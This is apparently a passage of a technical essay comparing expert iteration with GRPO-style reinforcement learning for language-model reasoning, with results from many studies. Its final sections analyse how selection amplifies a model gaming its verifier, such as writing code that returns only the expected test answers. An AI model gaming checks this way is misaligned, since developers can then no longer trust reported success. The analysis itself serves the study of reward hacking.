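Training on correct expert solutions in mathematics made the model worse at mathematics. Training on the original medical text lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 91.8% to 36.4%, while training on rewritten medical text lowered it only to 83.3%. But the model scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on the rewritten medical text (52.3%) than after training on the original (61.4%).

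The rewriting method aims at the same distribution q, but starts from an expert solution because the model would rarely or never find a correct one unaided. It cuts the current text at a random point and has the model, with the expert solution in its prompt, continue in its own words. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′) / p(x)] · [κ(x|x′) / κ(x′|x)]}.

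Here p is the probability of the text under the base model *without* the expert solution, and κ is the probability of proposing one version from the other *with* the solution provided. The first ratio favours text that the model could plausibly have written alone. The second corrects for some versions being more likely to be proposed than others. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. With enough steps, its samples would follow q exactly, provided that the proposals stay correct and can reach every acceptable solution.

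Karan and colleagues use ten steps at each stage as the text grows. On chemistry, more steps brought the text closer to the model's own distribution, and accuracy after training tended to rise. A single rewrite with no accept-or-reject step reached only 61.3%, about the same as the untouched expert text. The rewritten text is also specific to one model. Solutions rewritten for Olmo, a different open model, worked very badly as training data for Qwen.

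Tree search is another way to reach rare solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, so the developer needs around 35 attempts, or 350 steps, to get one solution. If a checker can recognise a bad step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry that step alone, and the expected total falls to about 14 steps. Each step is still something the model readily writes, so the text stays closer to the model's own distribution than a teacher's text would. This reduction in steps depends on the checker, and real checkers of single steps are imperfect.

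*rStar-Math* (early 2025) is the best-known example of using search to generate training solutions. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a small model writes each step as an explanation and Python code, and the system runs the code to check the step. The search explores many continuations and returns complete solutions for training. A second model scores individual steps to guide the search and improves along with the first. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH and solved 53.3% of problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Running the code catches arithmetic slips and broken programs, but it doesn't catch steps whose code runs correctly but solves the wrong problem. *ReST-MCTS** (2024) had earlier combined self-training with a search guided by step scores.

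### The filter

Correct answers with wrong reasoning are a bigger problem on hard prompts. Suppose that on every problem, 1% of the model's samples reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. If another 80% reach it by sound reasoning, about one accepted solution in 80 is faulty. If only another 2% do, one in three is faulty. Quotas for hard problems therefore also bring more faulty reasoning into the training data.

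Lucky guesses may partly explain why the answers got shorter in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Some accepted answers had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning, although the model was prompted to reason. If these were lucky guesses, fine-tuning on them would teach the model to guess.

One response is to filter individual steps. Slinko and colleagues masked harmful steps in failed agent runs, meaning that they left those steps out of the loss. Their critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled 5,000 runs for $660. But on 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 60% of the steps it marked as harmful were in fact harmful.

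Even so, masking helped when Slinko and colleagues trained on failed runs alone, raising the score from 28.5% to 29.7%. But when they trained on both failed and successful runs and masked the steps the critic had marked in the successful ones too, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. They had instructed the critic to compare each step with the shortest correct path it could imagine, so it may have marked exploration that the successful runs needed, though they don't test this explanation.

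Another response is to look for agreement between samples, as in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*. A guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time, but four guesses are all right only 0.4% of the time. The same is true of a sound method that works 25% of the time, so requiring all four samples to be correct would remove hard problems along with the guesses and undo the effect of a difficulty quota.

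A model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that harder problems usually produce a wider range of wrong answers, but that on some of them the model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Without an answer key, a filter based on agreement would accept those errors.

*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) chooses among correct solutions by how uncertain the model was while writing them. The entropy at each position is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a possible next token and the sum covers all such tokens. It is near zero when only one continuation is likely and high when several are. Li, Ma and colleagues add up the entropy at the 0.5% of positions in a solution where it is highest. They reason that these positions mark real decisions, so a correct solution with a high total got through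 more difficult choices.

One experiment drew 32 solutions per problem from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and discarded the wrong ones. It then either kept the top two or eight for each problem, or pooled the remaining solutions from all problems and kept the same total number. The scores are averages over seven sets of competition problems.

| Solutions kept | Two per problem | Same total, pooled | Eight per problem | Same total, pooled |
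|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 28.3% |
| Longest | 28.8% | 27.1% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Lowest entropy sum | 27.3% | 10.9% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Highest entropy sum | 30.1% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 29.9% |

Choosing the solutions with the highest totals always worked best, but it beat random choice by only 0.8 to 1.2 points when each problem kept its own solutions. Pooling did worse under every rule, probably because it leaves some problems with no examples. The very low scores with pooled data show that a bad rule can do a lot of damage even when every example is correct.

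The entropy sum partly measures length, because a longer solution has more positions in its top 0.5%. When Li and colleagues selected data for ordinary fine-tuning, using the sum gave 31.3% accuracy, compared with 29.1% for choosing the longest solutions and 26.0% for using the average over the same positions. A model trained on solutions selected by the sum will probably write longer solutions too.

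### How a secondary rule becomes a habit

When several outputs pass the main check, the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. The model learns as much from this rule as from the reward.

*EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by searching the web, alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected rollouts. Three filters select the rollouts. The first keeps only those with a correct answer in the right format. When several rollouts answer the same question, the second keeps the one with the most search calls. The third pools the data from all iterations so far and keeps the 2,000 rollouts with the most calls. Zhang and colleagues favored rollouts with many calls because these seemed to contain more useful reasoning.

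The average number of searches on test questions rose with each iteration, although most questions needed only three searches. The reward has no term for searching, so the selection rules are the obvious cause, but reinforcement learning on correct answers could also have encouraged more searching. Accuracy also improved, and after three iterations the model averaged 76.2% on the four question sets related to its training, compared with 73.8% for reinforcement learning alone. The extra searches may therefore have been useful, but the rules would have favoured pointless searches just as strongly.

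Selecting for short solutions also affects what the model learns. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, sampled eight solutions per problem and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the shortest correct one. Its correct answers on GSM8K then averaged about 273 tokens, compared with 296 for the same model trained with GRPO, which did not select for short solutions. The accuracy of the model trained on the shortest solutions also fell slightly from its starting level.

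### Diversity over repeated rounds

A model's outputs may become more alike over repeated rounds of selection. *DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary self-improvement with a version that selects training examples partly for variety. The ordinary version's outputs were less varied on six measures of diversity in every round, and the gap widened over time.

Many papers check for this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three rounds of self-training raised Gemma 3 4B's pass@1 on a set of logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 went from 78.0% to 78.8%. On competition mathematics, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without losing many of them or gaining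 many new ones.

Pass@k doesn't show whether a model's solutions stayed varied. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which depends only on p and k. A model that uses five methods and a model that uses one have the same pass@k on a problem if they solve it equally often.

Rath and colleagues measured the variety directly and found that it increased under RFT. In all three of their training runs, token entropy rose and the model gave more distinct answers per problem, though much of the increase in distinct answers came from wrong ones. On the hardest MATH problems, the RFT model scored 3 to 3.5 points lower than the original with one, two or four attempts. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and the selection rule was unusual, so the result may not carry over to other setups, but it shows that diversity can increase while coverage falls.

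A developer can limit the narrowing by keeping several distinct solutions per problem, as Yuan and colleagues did. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) keeps only one unique solution per question and replaces the whole training set each round, so that a growing dataset can't explain any gain. The model still improved, though the researchers also saw gains when they let varied solutions accumulate.

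A model can learn to solve problems it never solves by itself only if the training data contains something its own samples lack. When Karan and colleagues trained Olmo on rewritten expert solutions to chemistry problems, its pass@k stayed well above the original model's even at the largest k they tested. On some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, the trained model succeeded more than half the time.

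## Comparison with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

Expert iteration and policy-gradient methods can start from the same model, prompts and verifier, but they use the verifier's scores differently. Expert iteration discards the failed outputs and fine-tunes the model on the rest. A policy-gradient method gives every output a positive or negative weight, called its *advantage*, and raises or lowers the output's probability accordingly.

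PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and bases the advantage on how the actual reward compares with the prediction. GRPO does without the extra network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

With rewards of one and zero, a single correct output in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the seven failures has about −0.4. If seven are correct, each success has an advantage of about 0.4 and the one failure has about −2.6. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt on that step.

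PPO and GRPO also draw new samples every few updates, whereas an expert-iteration run can make thousands of updates on one batch. Published comparisons conflict on whether any of this leads to a better model.

### Early results with Llama 2

In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained on human-written solutions and scored 41%. Expert iteration, with 96 samples per question, raised this to 48% in two rounds. PPO reached 44% with a reward only at the end of each solution, and 46% with guidance from a reward model. Without the initial training on human solutions, PPO scored 32% on GSM8K and expert iteration 31%, but on SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% and PPO 44%.

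After fine-tuning on human solutions, PPO needed about 60,000 samples to reach its best score, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling.

Havrilla and colleagues attribute the similar results to limited exploration. With 96 attempts per question, the expert-iteration model solved 80% of the test questions and the PPO model solved 77%. A model trained only on the human solutions, for half the usual time, solved 76%. Neither method found many solutions that light fine-tuning couldn't reach, so PPO's more elaborate algorithm had little extra to learn from.

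The comparison was not fully controlled, because PPO continued from the fine-tuned model while expert iteration restarted from the base model each round, and the two sampled at different temperatures. The result may also depend on the reward, which was an answer key. Havrilla and colleagues point to earlier studies in which PPO did better than expert iteration at satisfying human preferences, where the reward comes from an unreliable model. They suggest that PPO works better with a flawed reward because it penalises the policy for moving far from where it started, and expert iteration has no such penalty built in.

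### Filtering with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues ran a version of expert iteration that is much closer to reinforcement learning. Their RAFT model trained on its correct solutions to one batch of problems, then sampled solutions to new problems. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. "Clipped weights" refers to their correction for samples that have become off-policy.

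| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with clipped weights | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The improved RAFT finished within a point of GRPO on both models and ahead of PPO. It learned faster at first, but slowed down after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

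### The same prompts and the same verifier

In October 2026, Chaudhry found a much larger gap on counting problems. One example is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the median. A program generates the problems and computes the answers.

Chaudhry made three training sets after measuring how often Qwen3-4B-Base, before any fine-tuning, solved each problem in eight attempts. The easy set has 100 problems that the model solved at least six times. The mixed set has 33 easy problems, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 hard ones, which the model solved once or never. The curated set has the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model solved sometimes but not always, because GRPO learns only when a group of attempts at a problem includes both successes and failures.

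For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the untrained model and tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each set, for 27 runs in all. Chaudhry did not tune GRPO, but ran it for 300 steps with a recipe from earlier work. Each step drew eight solutions to each of eight problems, for a total of 19,200 samples, the same number as RFT had on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry trained each combination of method and problem set three times with different random seeds, and also tried three rounds of RFT on the curated set.

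| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of random samples | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
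| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO beat single-round RFT in greedy accuracy by 8.4 points when trained on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard test problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these and the RFT models did no better, but GRPO reached 40.7% with the easy set, 58.0% with the mixed set and 52.7% with the curated set. On easy test problems, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%.

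The correctness reward was essential. With the same recipe, greedy accuracy fell to 47.7% when rewards were random and to 63.7% when the reward only required stating an answer in the right format.

The GRPO models wrote longer solutions than the RFT models and hit the length limit more often, and cut-off solutions were marked wrong. To check whether this could affect the ranking, Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT solution as right and every cut-off GRPO solution as wrong. GRPO still led by at least 6 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' solutions, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

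These results cover one synthetic task and one small model, and Chaudhry trained only a small set of added parameters, not the whole network. Running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by 2.3 points, nearly as much as some of the smaller effects. Chaudhry planned the comparison of the two methods in advance only for the curated set, where GRPO had more samples than RFT (19,200 against 14,016).

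The RFT baseline is a bigger concern. Single-round RFT hardly improved greedy accuracy, so the gap between the methods is about the same as GRPO's entire gain. Chaudhry ran only one round of sampling, from the untrained model, and kept every correct solution, which filled the training data with easy problems. A developer could change both choices and still be doing expert iteration.

### Why GRPO did better

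GRPO learns from failures, uses fresher samples and in effect selects its own prompts. Any of these could explain its lead.

**Learning from failures.** Xiong and colleagues investigated why RAFT slowed down and found that its entropy had dropped quickly, so it was trying fewer alternatives. GRPO's entropy fell more slowly, which they attribute to its training on failed samples. Changing the clipping rule kept RAFT's entropy higher and improved its later results, so the loss of variety probably caused some of the slowdown. Chaudhry cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that fits this account. Reinforcing only correct outputs raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k, while penalising only incorrect ones often matched GRPO.

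Training on failed outputs can't have helped much in Xiong and colleagues' setting, because a method that ignored them scored within a point of GRPO. Plain REINFORCE, which used them, scored lower than the improved RAFT on both models.

Sampling in three rounds instead of one recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points in Chaudhry's experiment, or about 30%, though the larger training set may have contributed. But GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, so three rounds may capture only part of the benefit of fresh samples. Chaudhry didn't test a version of RFT that resamples at every step, which would be much closer to what Xiong and colleagues did.

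Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to the fact that GRPO ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. In their version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer has a reward of −1, so training on a prompt with four wrong answers makes all four less likely, with no correct answer to reinforce. Removing such prompts gave the largest improvement. Removing prompts with only correct answers did little by itself, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. With both kinds of prompt removed, REINFORCE scored 56.4% on the Qwen model, level with GRPO.

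This can't explain why GRPO beats RFT, though, because RFT already discards prompts with no correct answers. Chaudhry had predicted that training RFT on the curated problems would close most of its gap with GRPO, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated problems than on the full mixed set. That difference is small enough that curation may have done no harm, but it clearly didn't help.

A fixed list of problems differs from GRPO's selection in at least two ways. First, GRPO's selection changes as the model improves. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end, so GRPO trained less and less on problems the model had mastered. Second, GRPO balances the problems it uses. The positive advantages add up to 2.6 both for a problem with one success in eight and for a problem with seven, whereas RFT gets seven times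 as many examples from the easier problem. This balance would fit with GRPO's gains on hard problems. A quota of solutions per problem, like the one Tong and colleagues used, would test this explanation, and Chaudhry mentions that it might narrow the gap.

Judging from the two studies together, most of Chaudhry's gap probably comes from how RFT got its data (one old batch, 100 problems or fewer, mostly easy examples) and less from the missing failures. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have settled the question by testing RFT on Chaudhry's problems with fresh samples at every step and equal numbers per problem.

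### New abilities or more reliable ones

GRPO made Chaudhry's model much more reliable, but the model didn't solve a wider range of problems. None of the trained models beat the untrained one when each had 64 attempts. This is limited evidence, because the untrained model solved 98 of the 100 test problems, which left almost no room to improve.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of 120 AIME problems. GRPO raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on a single attempt from about 10% to about 20%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the untrained model solved 61.6%.

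Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why one would expect this. If no sample solves a problem, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Meanwhile, the policy gets narrower and can lose rare solutions it used to find. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to expert iteration.

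*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally. A model that loses these rare solutions can therefore get better on the first try but become less useful in a system that makes many tries.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the main reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256 but narrows the policy, and most training goes to problems like this.

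One study tracked the problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight samples raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above its level before training. Every sample in those updates is a failure, so the model learns only by making its wrong answers less likely. RFT would have no training data in this setting because it trains only on correct samples.

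This may be compatible with Xiong and colleagues' finding that such problems harm training, because that study measured average reward. Training could plausibly lower a model's accuracy per attempt and still widen the range of problems it can solve.

The gains are small, however. Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more of the test's 30 problems. On the other three tests the gain was 0.4 points or less.

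A model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, this will happen about 77% of the time. If training then raises its success rate to one in 100, it will usually succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and the problem will appear to have gone from impossible to solvable. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with training that only makes very rare successes more common.

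At some point, the distinction between learning new skills and improving existing ones stops being useful, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes roughly this position. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it solves it about once in 13. The model could already do each step, but for anyone using it, the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

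Another test for new abilities is whether the model can combine skills in ways it hasn't practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. Longer chains might only require repeating the same kind of step. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate the ability to solve longer problems from the ability to solve problems with new structures. They used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures it hadn't seen, though some deeply nested ones remained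 difficult.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning gave a seven-billion-parameter model high accuracy on isolated mathematical skills, often above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combine those skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that call for a different kind of strategy.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside the model whose measured role in reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The researchers take this as direct evidence that training builds something new, but the model may instead have learned to use features it already had.

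Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which tokens accounted for the trained model's gain in accuracy. They let the untrained model write AIME solutions, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they substituted the trained model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy by more than half, even though the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work.

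They also made the untrained model favour its own more probable solutions, without further training. This helped on easier problems but not on the AIME. So GRPO had done more than strengthen the model's existing preferences. It had changed a small number of the model's choices, and the new choices at those points mattered most. Where the two models disagreed, using the trained model's choices added 5.2 points to the accuracy achieved with the "Alright" opening alone, while using the untrained model's most probable token added only 1.5. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this shows new reasoning, since the combination is a different policy from either model.

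Researchers disagree less about the effect of training on data that contains outside knowledge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute over reinforcement learning unresolved, but reports that learning from a stronger teacher does expand what a model can solve. In Karan and colleagues' experiments on hard mathematics, GRPO reached 45.7%, fine-tuning on the rewritten expert solutions reached 49.5%, and GRPO after that fine-tuning reached 54.5%. The comparison favours fine-tuning because ordinary GRPO did not use the expert solutions, but a variant that did use them still reached only 47.0%. The content of the data seems to have mattered more here than the training algorithm.

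The same is true of strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model an unfamiliar form of arithmetic in which symbols replace the numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. They fine-tuned one version of the model on solutions that work forwards, another on solutions that work backwards, and a third on a random mixture. All three versions had about 80% accuracy before the researchers trained them with GRPO on longer problems.

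The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The third model passed 95% because it learned which strategy to use for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in any run. GRPO selected among the model's existing strategies and made some of them more accurate. Expert iteration would presumably select similarly, since solutions that use the better strategy pass the filter more often. Either method would also favour a strategy that exploits flaws in the verifier, if the model already uses it occasionally.

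## How selection multiplies rare high-scoring behaviour

Suppose a model games its verifier once in a thousand attempts, for example by writing code that only returns the expected answers to the known tests. How common this becomes under expert iteration depends on how the developer selects examples and how often the model solves the task properly.

The arithmetic is simplest under *perfect imitation*, which means that after each round the model produces each kind of output exactly as often as it occurs in the kept data. Real fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way towards those frequencies, but the assumption separates the effect of selection from the other effects of training.

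### Gaming that passes a threshold

Suppose that on one prompt, 0.1% of the model's outputs reach the threshold by gaming, 19.9% reach it honestly and 80% fail. Keeping only the one in five that pass makes both kinds of success five times as common, so gaming makes up 0.5% of the kept data. In the next round every output passes, so the filter removes nothing and gaming stays at 0.5% however many rounds follow.

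With a finite dataset, the share of gaming outputs drifts randomly. If 500 outputs survive the filter, 2.5 of them are gaming on average, and there is an 8% chance that none are. In that case, a model that imitates the data perfectly never games this prompt again. The share can also drift upwards. In population genetics, a trait that neither helps nor hurts eventually takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, which is 0.5% here, and otherwise dies out.

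A prompt is much more dangerous if the model can't solve it honestly, either because the task is too hard or because its tests are broken and reject every honest solution. If the model games such a prompt once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples have a 9.5% chance of including a gaming output. Any gaming outputs found become the only training examples for that prompt, so a model that imitates them perfectly will game it every time after one round. The discovery rate therefore matters most on these prompts, and letting the model see its score and try again can raise that rate.

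How much this affects the whole dataset depends on how the developer balances the prompts. For example, a set of 1,000 prompts might contain 900 like the first example and 100 with no honest solution.

| Rule | Gaming examples | All examples | Share of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 100 samples per prompt and keep everything that passes | 100 | 18,010 | 0.6% |
| Draw 100 samples per prompt and keep one that passes | 14 | 910 | 1.5% |
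| Keep sampling until every prompt has one that passes | 105 | 1,000 | 10.5% |

The last rule is an extreme version of Tong and colleagues' quotas. It needs about 1,000 samples for each unsolvable prompt, and every solution it yields there is gaming. A developer who sets quotas should probably give up on a prompt after some number of failures, or at least read the solutions that took longest to find.

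### Keeping only the highest score

Best-of-n can keep multiplying the same behaviour round after round. Suppose that the developer draws 16 outputs per prompt and keeps the best, and that gaming always scores strictly higher than anything else. The kept output is honest only if all 16 are honest. If the model games with probability p, that has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁶, and this becomes the new chance of an honest output. The next round raises it to the 16th power again, so after k rounds the rate of gaming is

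1 − (1 − p)^(16^k).

With best-of-16 selection, a high-scoring behaviour that appears in 0.1% of outputs rises to 1.6% after one round, 22.6% after two and 98.3% after three. Smaller samples only delay this rise. Six rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as three rounds of best-of-16, because 4⁶ and 16³ both equal 4,096.

The assumption that gaming scores *strictly* highest matters a great deal. Suppose that a share h of the model's outputs, initially 1%, are honest and score even higher than gaming. The rate of gaming after k rounds is then (1 − h)^(16^k) − (1 − h − p)^(16^k). Gaming rises at first because it outscores most other outputs, then falls as the better honest outputs replace it.

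| How the developer selects | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, with 19.9% honest success | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Threshold rises to keep the top fifth each round | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Best of 4, gaming scores highest | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Best of 16, gaming scores highest | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 98.3% |
| Best of 16, with 1% honest outputs that score higher | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

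The second row resembles ReST's rising threshold and assumes that gamed outputs always pass it. A developer who watched only the first two rounds of the last row would see gaming increase seventeenfold and might stop a run in which it was about to decline. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and continue a run in which gaming will not decline, because after one round best-of-16 looks almost the same whether or not the better honest outputs exist.

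A yes-or-no verifier can't score gaming higher than honest success, so selection stops increasing gaming once every output passes. Graded scores, such as those from a reward model, are riskier in this respect because they can rank gaming above an honest answer.

Stopping the fine-tuning early also changes the mix. In the simplest model of a policy, each output has one adjustable score, and the probabilities depend on those scores. The first training step then raises the score of each passing output in proportion to its current probability. If honest success and gaming were single outputs with probabilities of 19.9% and 0.1%, the honest output's score would rise 199 times as much. Gaming's share of the successes would fall at first and recover only as the model fitted the data more closely. Policy-gradient methods have the same bias and renew it with each fresh set of samples. Geodesic's *toy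 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how such rich-get-richer dynamics make the outcome depend on the starting policy. In a real model, though, honest solutions are spread over many different texts while a trick may have one standard form, which could cancel or reverse the honest solutions' advantage.

### A limit on the multiplication

The factor of five in the first example is an instance of a general bound from decision theory. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest estimated utility. A *q-quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

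This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any cost that is never negative, including costs the designer hasn't thought of,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

A model that is fine-tuned on the top fifth of its own outputs and imitates them perfectly becomes a quantilizer with q = 0.2. Its rate of gaming can rise at most fivefold, which happens when every gaming output passes the filter. For best-of-n, the rate can rise at most n-fold, because each of the n samples has the original chance of being a gaming output. One round of best-of-16 can therefore raise a gaming rate of 0.1% to at most 1.6%, and the rate comes very close to that limit when gaming outputs score highest.

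The bound is reassuring only if the base distribution is safe enough to begin with. A limit of five gaming outputs in a thousand doesn't help if one in a thousand would already do intolerable harm. The bound also weakens with each round, because each round takes the last model as its new base. After three rounds of best-of-16, it allows a behaviour to become 4,096 times as common, which rules out nothing for a behaviour that starts at 0.1%.

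The other assumption is that selection only changes the probabilities of outputs the model already produces. But fine-tuning changes parameters that all prompts share, so a model that learns to exploit a broken test on one task may start to look for broken tests on another, where it almost never did so before. Taylor's theorem does not bound that increase.

### Where repeated selection ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied the long run in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their starting point is the way people choose among generated images: a model offers several, a user picks one, and the picks end up in the training data for the next model. In their theory, the user sees K samples and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. A higher-scoring output usually wins but doesn't have to.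 When K is very large, one round of retraining changes the probability of an output x to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^r(x).

If gaming scores one point more than everything else, its odds against the rest grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each round. Starting from 0.1%, it reaches half of all outputs after seven rounds. With an advantage of half a point, it takes fourteen. Under strict best-of-n, the size of the advantage doesn't matter, because even a hundredth of a point wins every comparison.

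Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the reward has an upper limit and the model can already reach it, repeated curation concentrates the model on the outputs with the maximum reward, and those outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other. As in the threshold example, gaming and honest success stay at 1 to 199 if they tie for the highest score. If only gaming gets the highest score, the model eventually produces nothing else.

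They also find that mixing enough fixed reference data with the curated samples in each round keeps the model close to where it began. This happens because choosing one of K samples multiplies the rate of any behaviour by at most K. If K is 4 and curated samples make up a fifth of the training set, the rate of gaming in the next model is at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times the current rate, plus whatever the reference data contributes. If the reference data contains no gaming, the rate falls by at least a fifth per round, even if a gaming sample is chosen whenever there is one. Clean human-written solutions can therefore reduce gaming as well as maintain quality, but they also slow the improvement the developer wanted.

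These results assume unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to match its training distribution exactly. Liu and colleagues object that theories of this kind leave out the finite-sample effects that govern self-improvement in mathematics. For rare gaming, the effect depends on the number of samples. If 0.1% of outputs are gaming, a round with 16 samples on each of 20 prompts will probably contain none, so selection will have nothing to amplify. With 16 samples on each of 20,000 prompts, the round will contain hundreds of gaming outputs.

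### When the largest scores are mostly error

A reward model can also misjudge outputs by varying amounts without the outputs using any distinct trick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. Its results depend on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Large errors become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution and are far more common under a *heavy-tailed* one, like the distribution of wealth or earthquake damage.

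This example compares how a filter behaves in the two cases. It assumes that true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that the error is independent of quality. In one case, the error follows the same normal distribution, and in the other, it exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x². The numbers are the average true quality of the kept outputs, in standard deviations above the model's usual average.

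| Share of outputs kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

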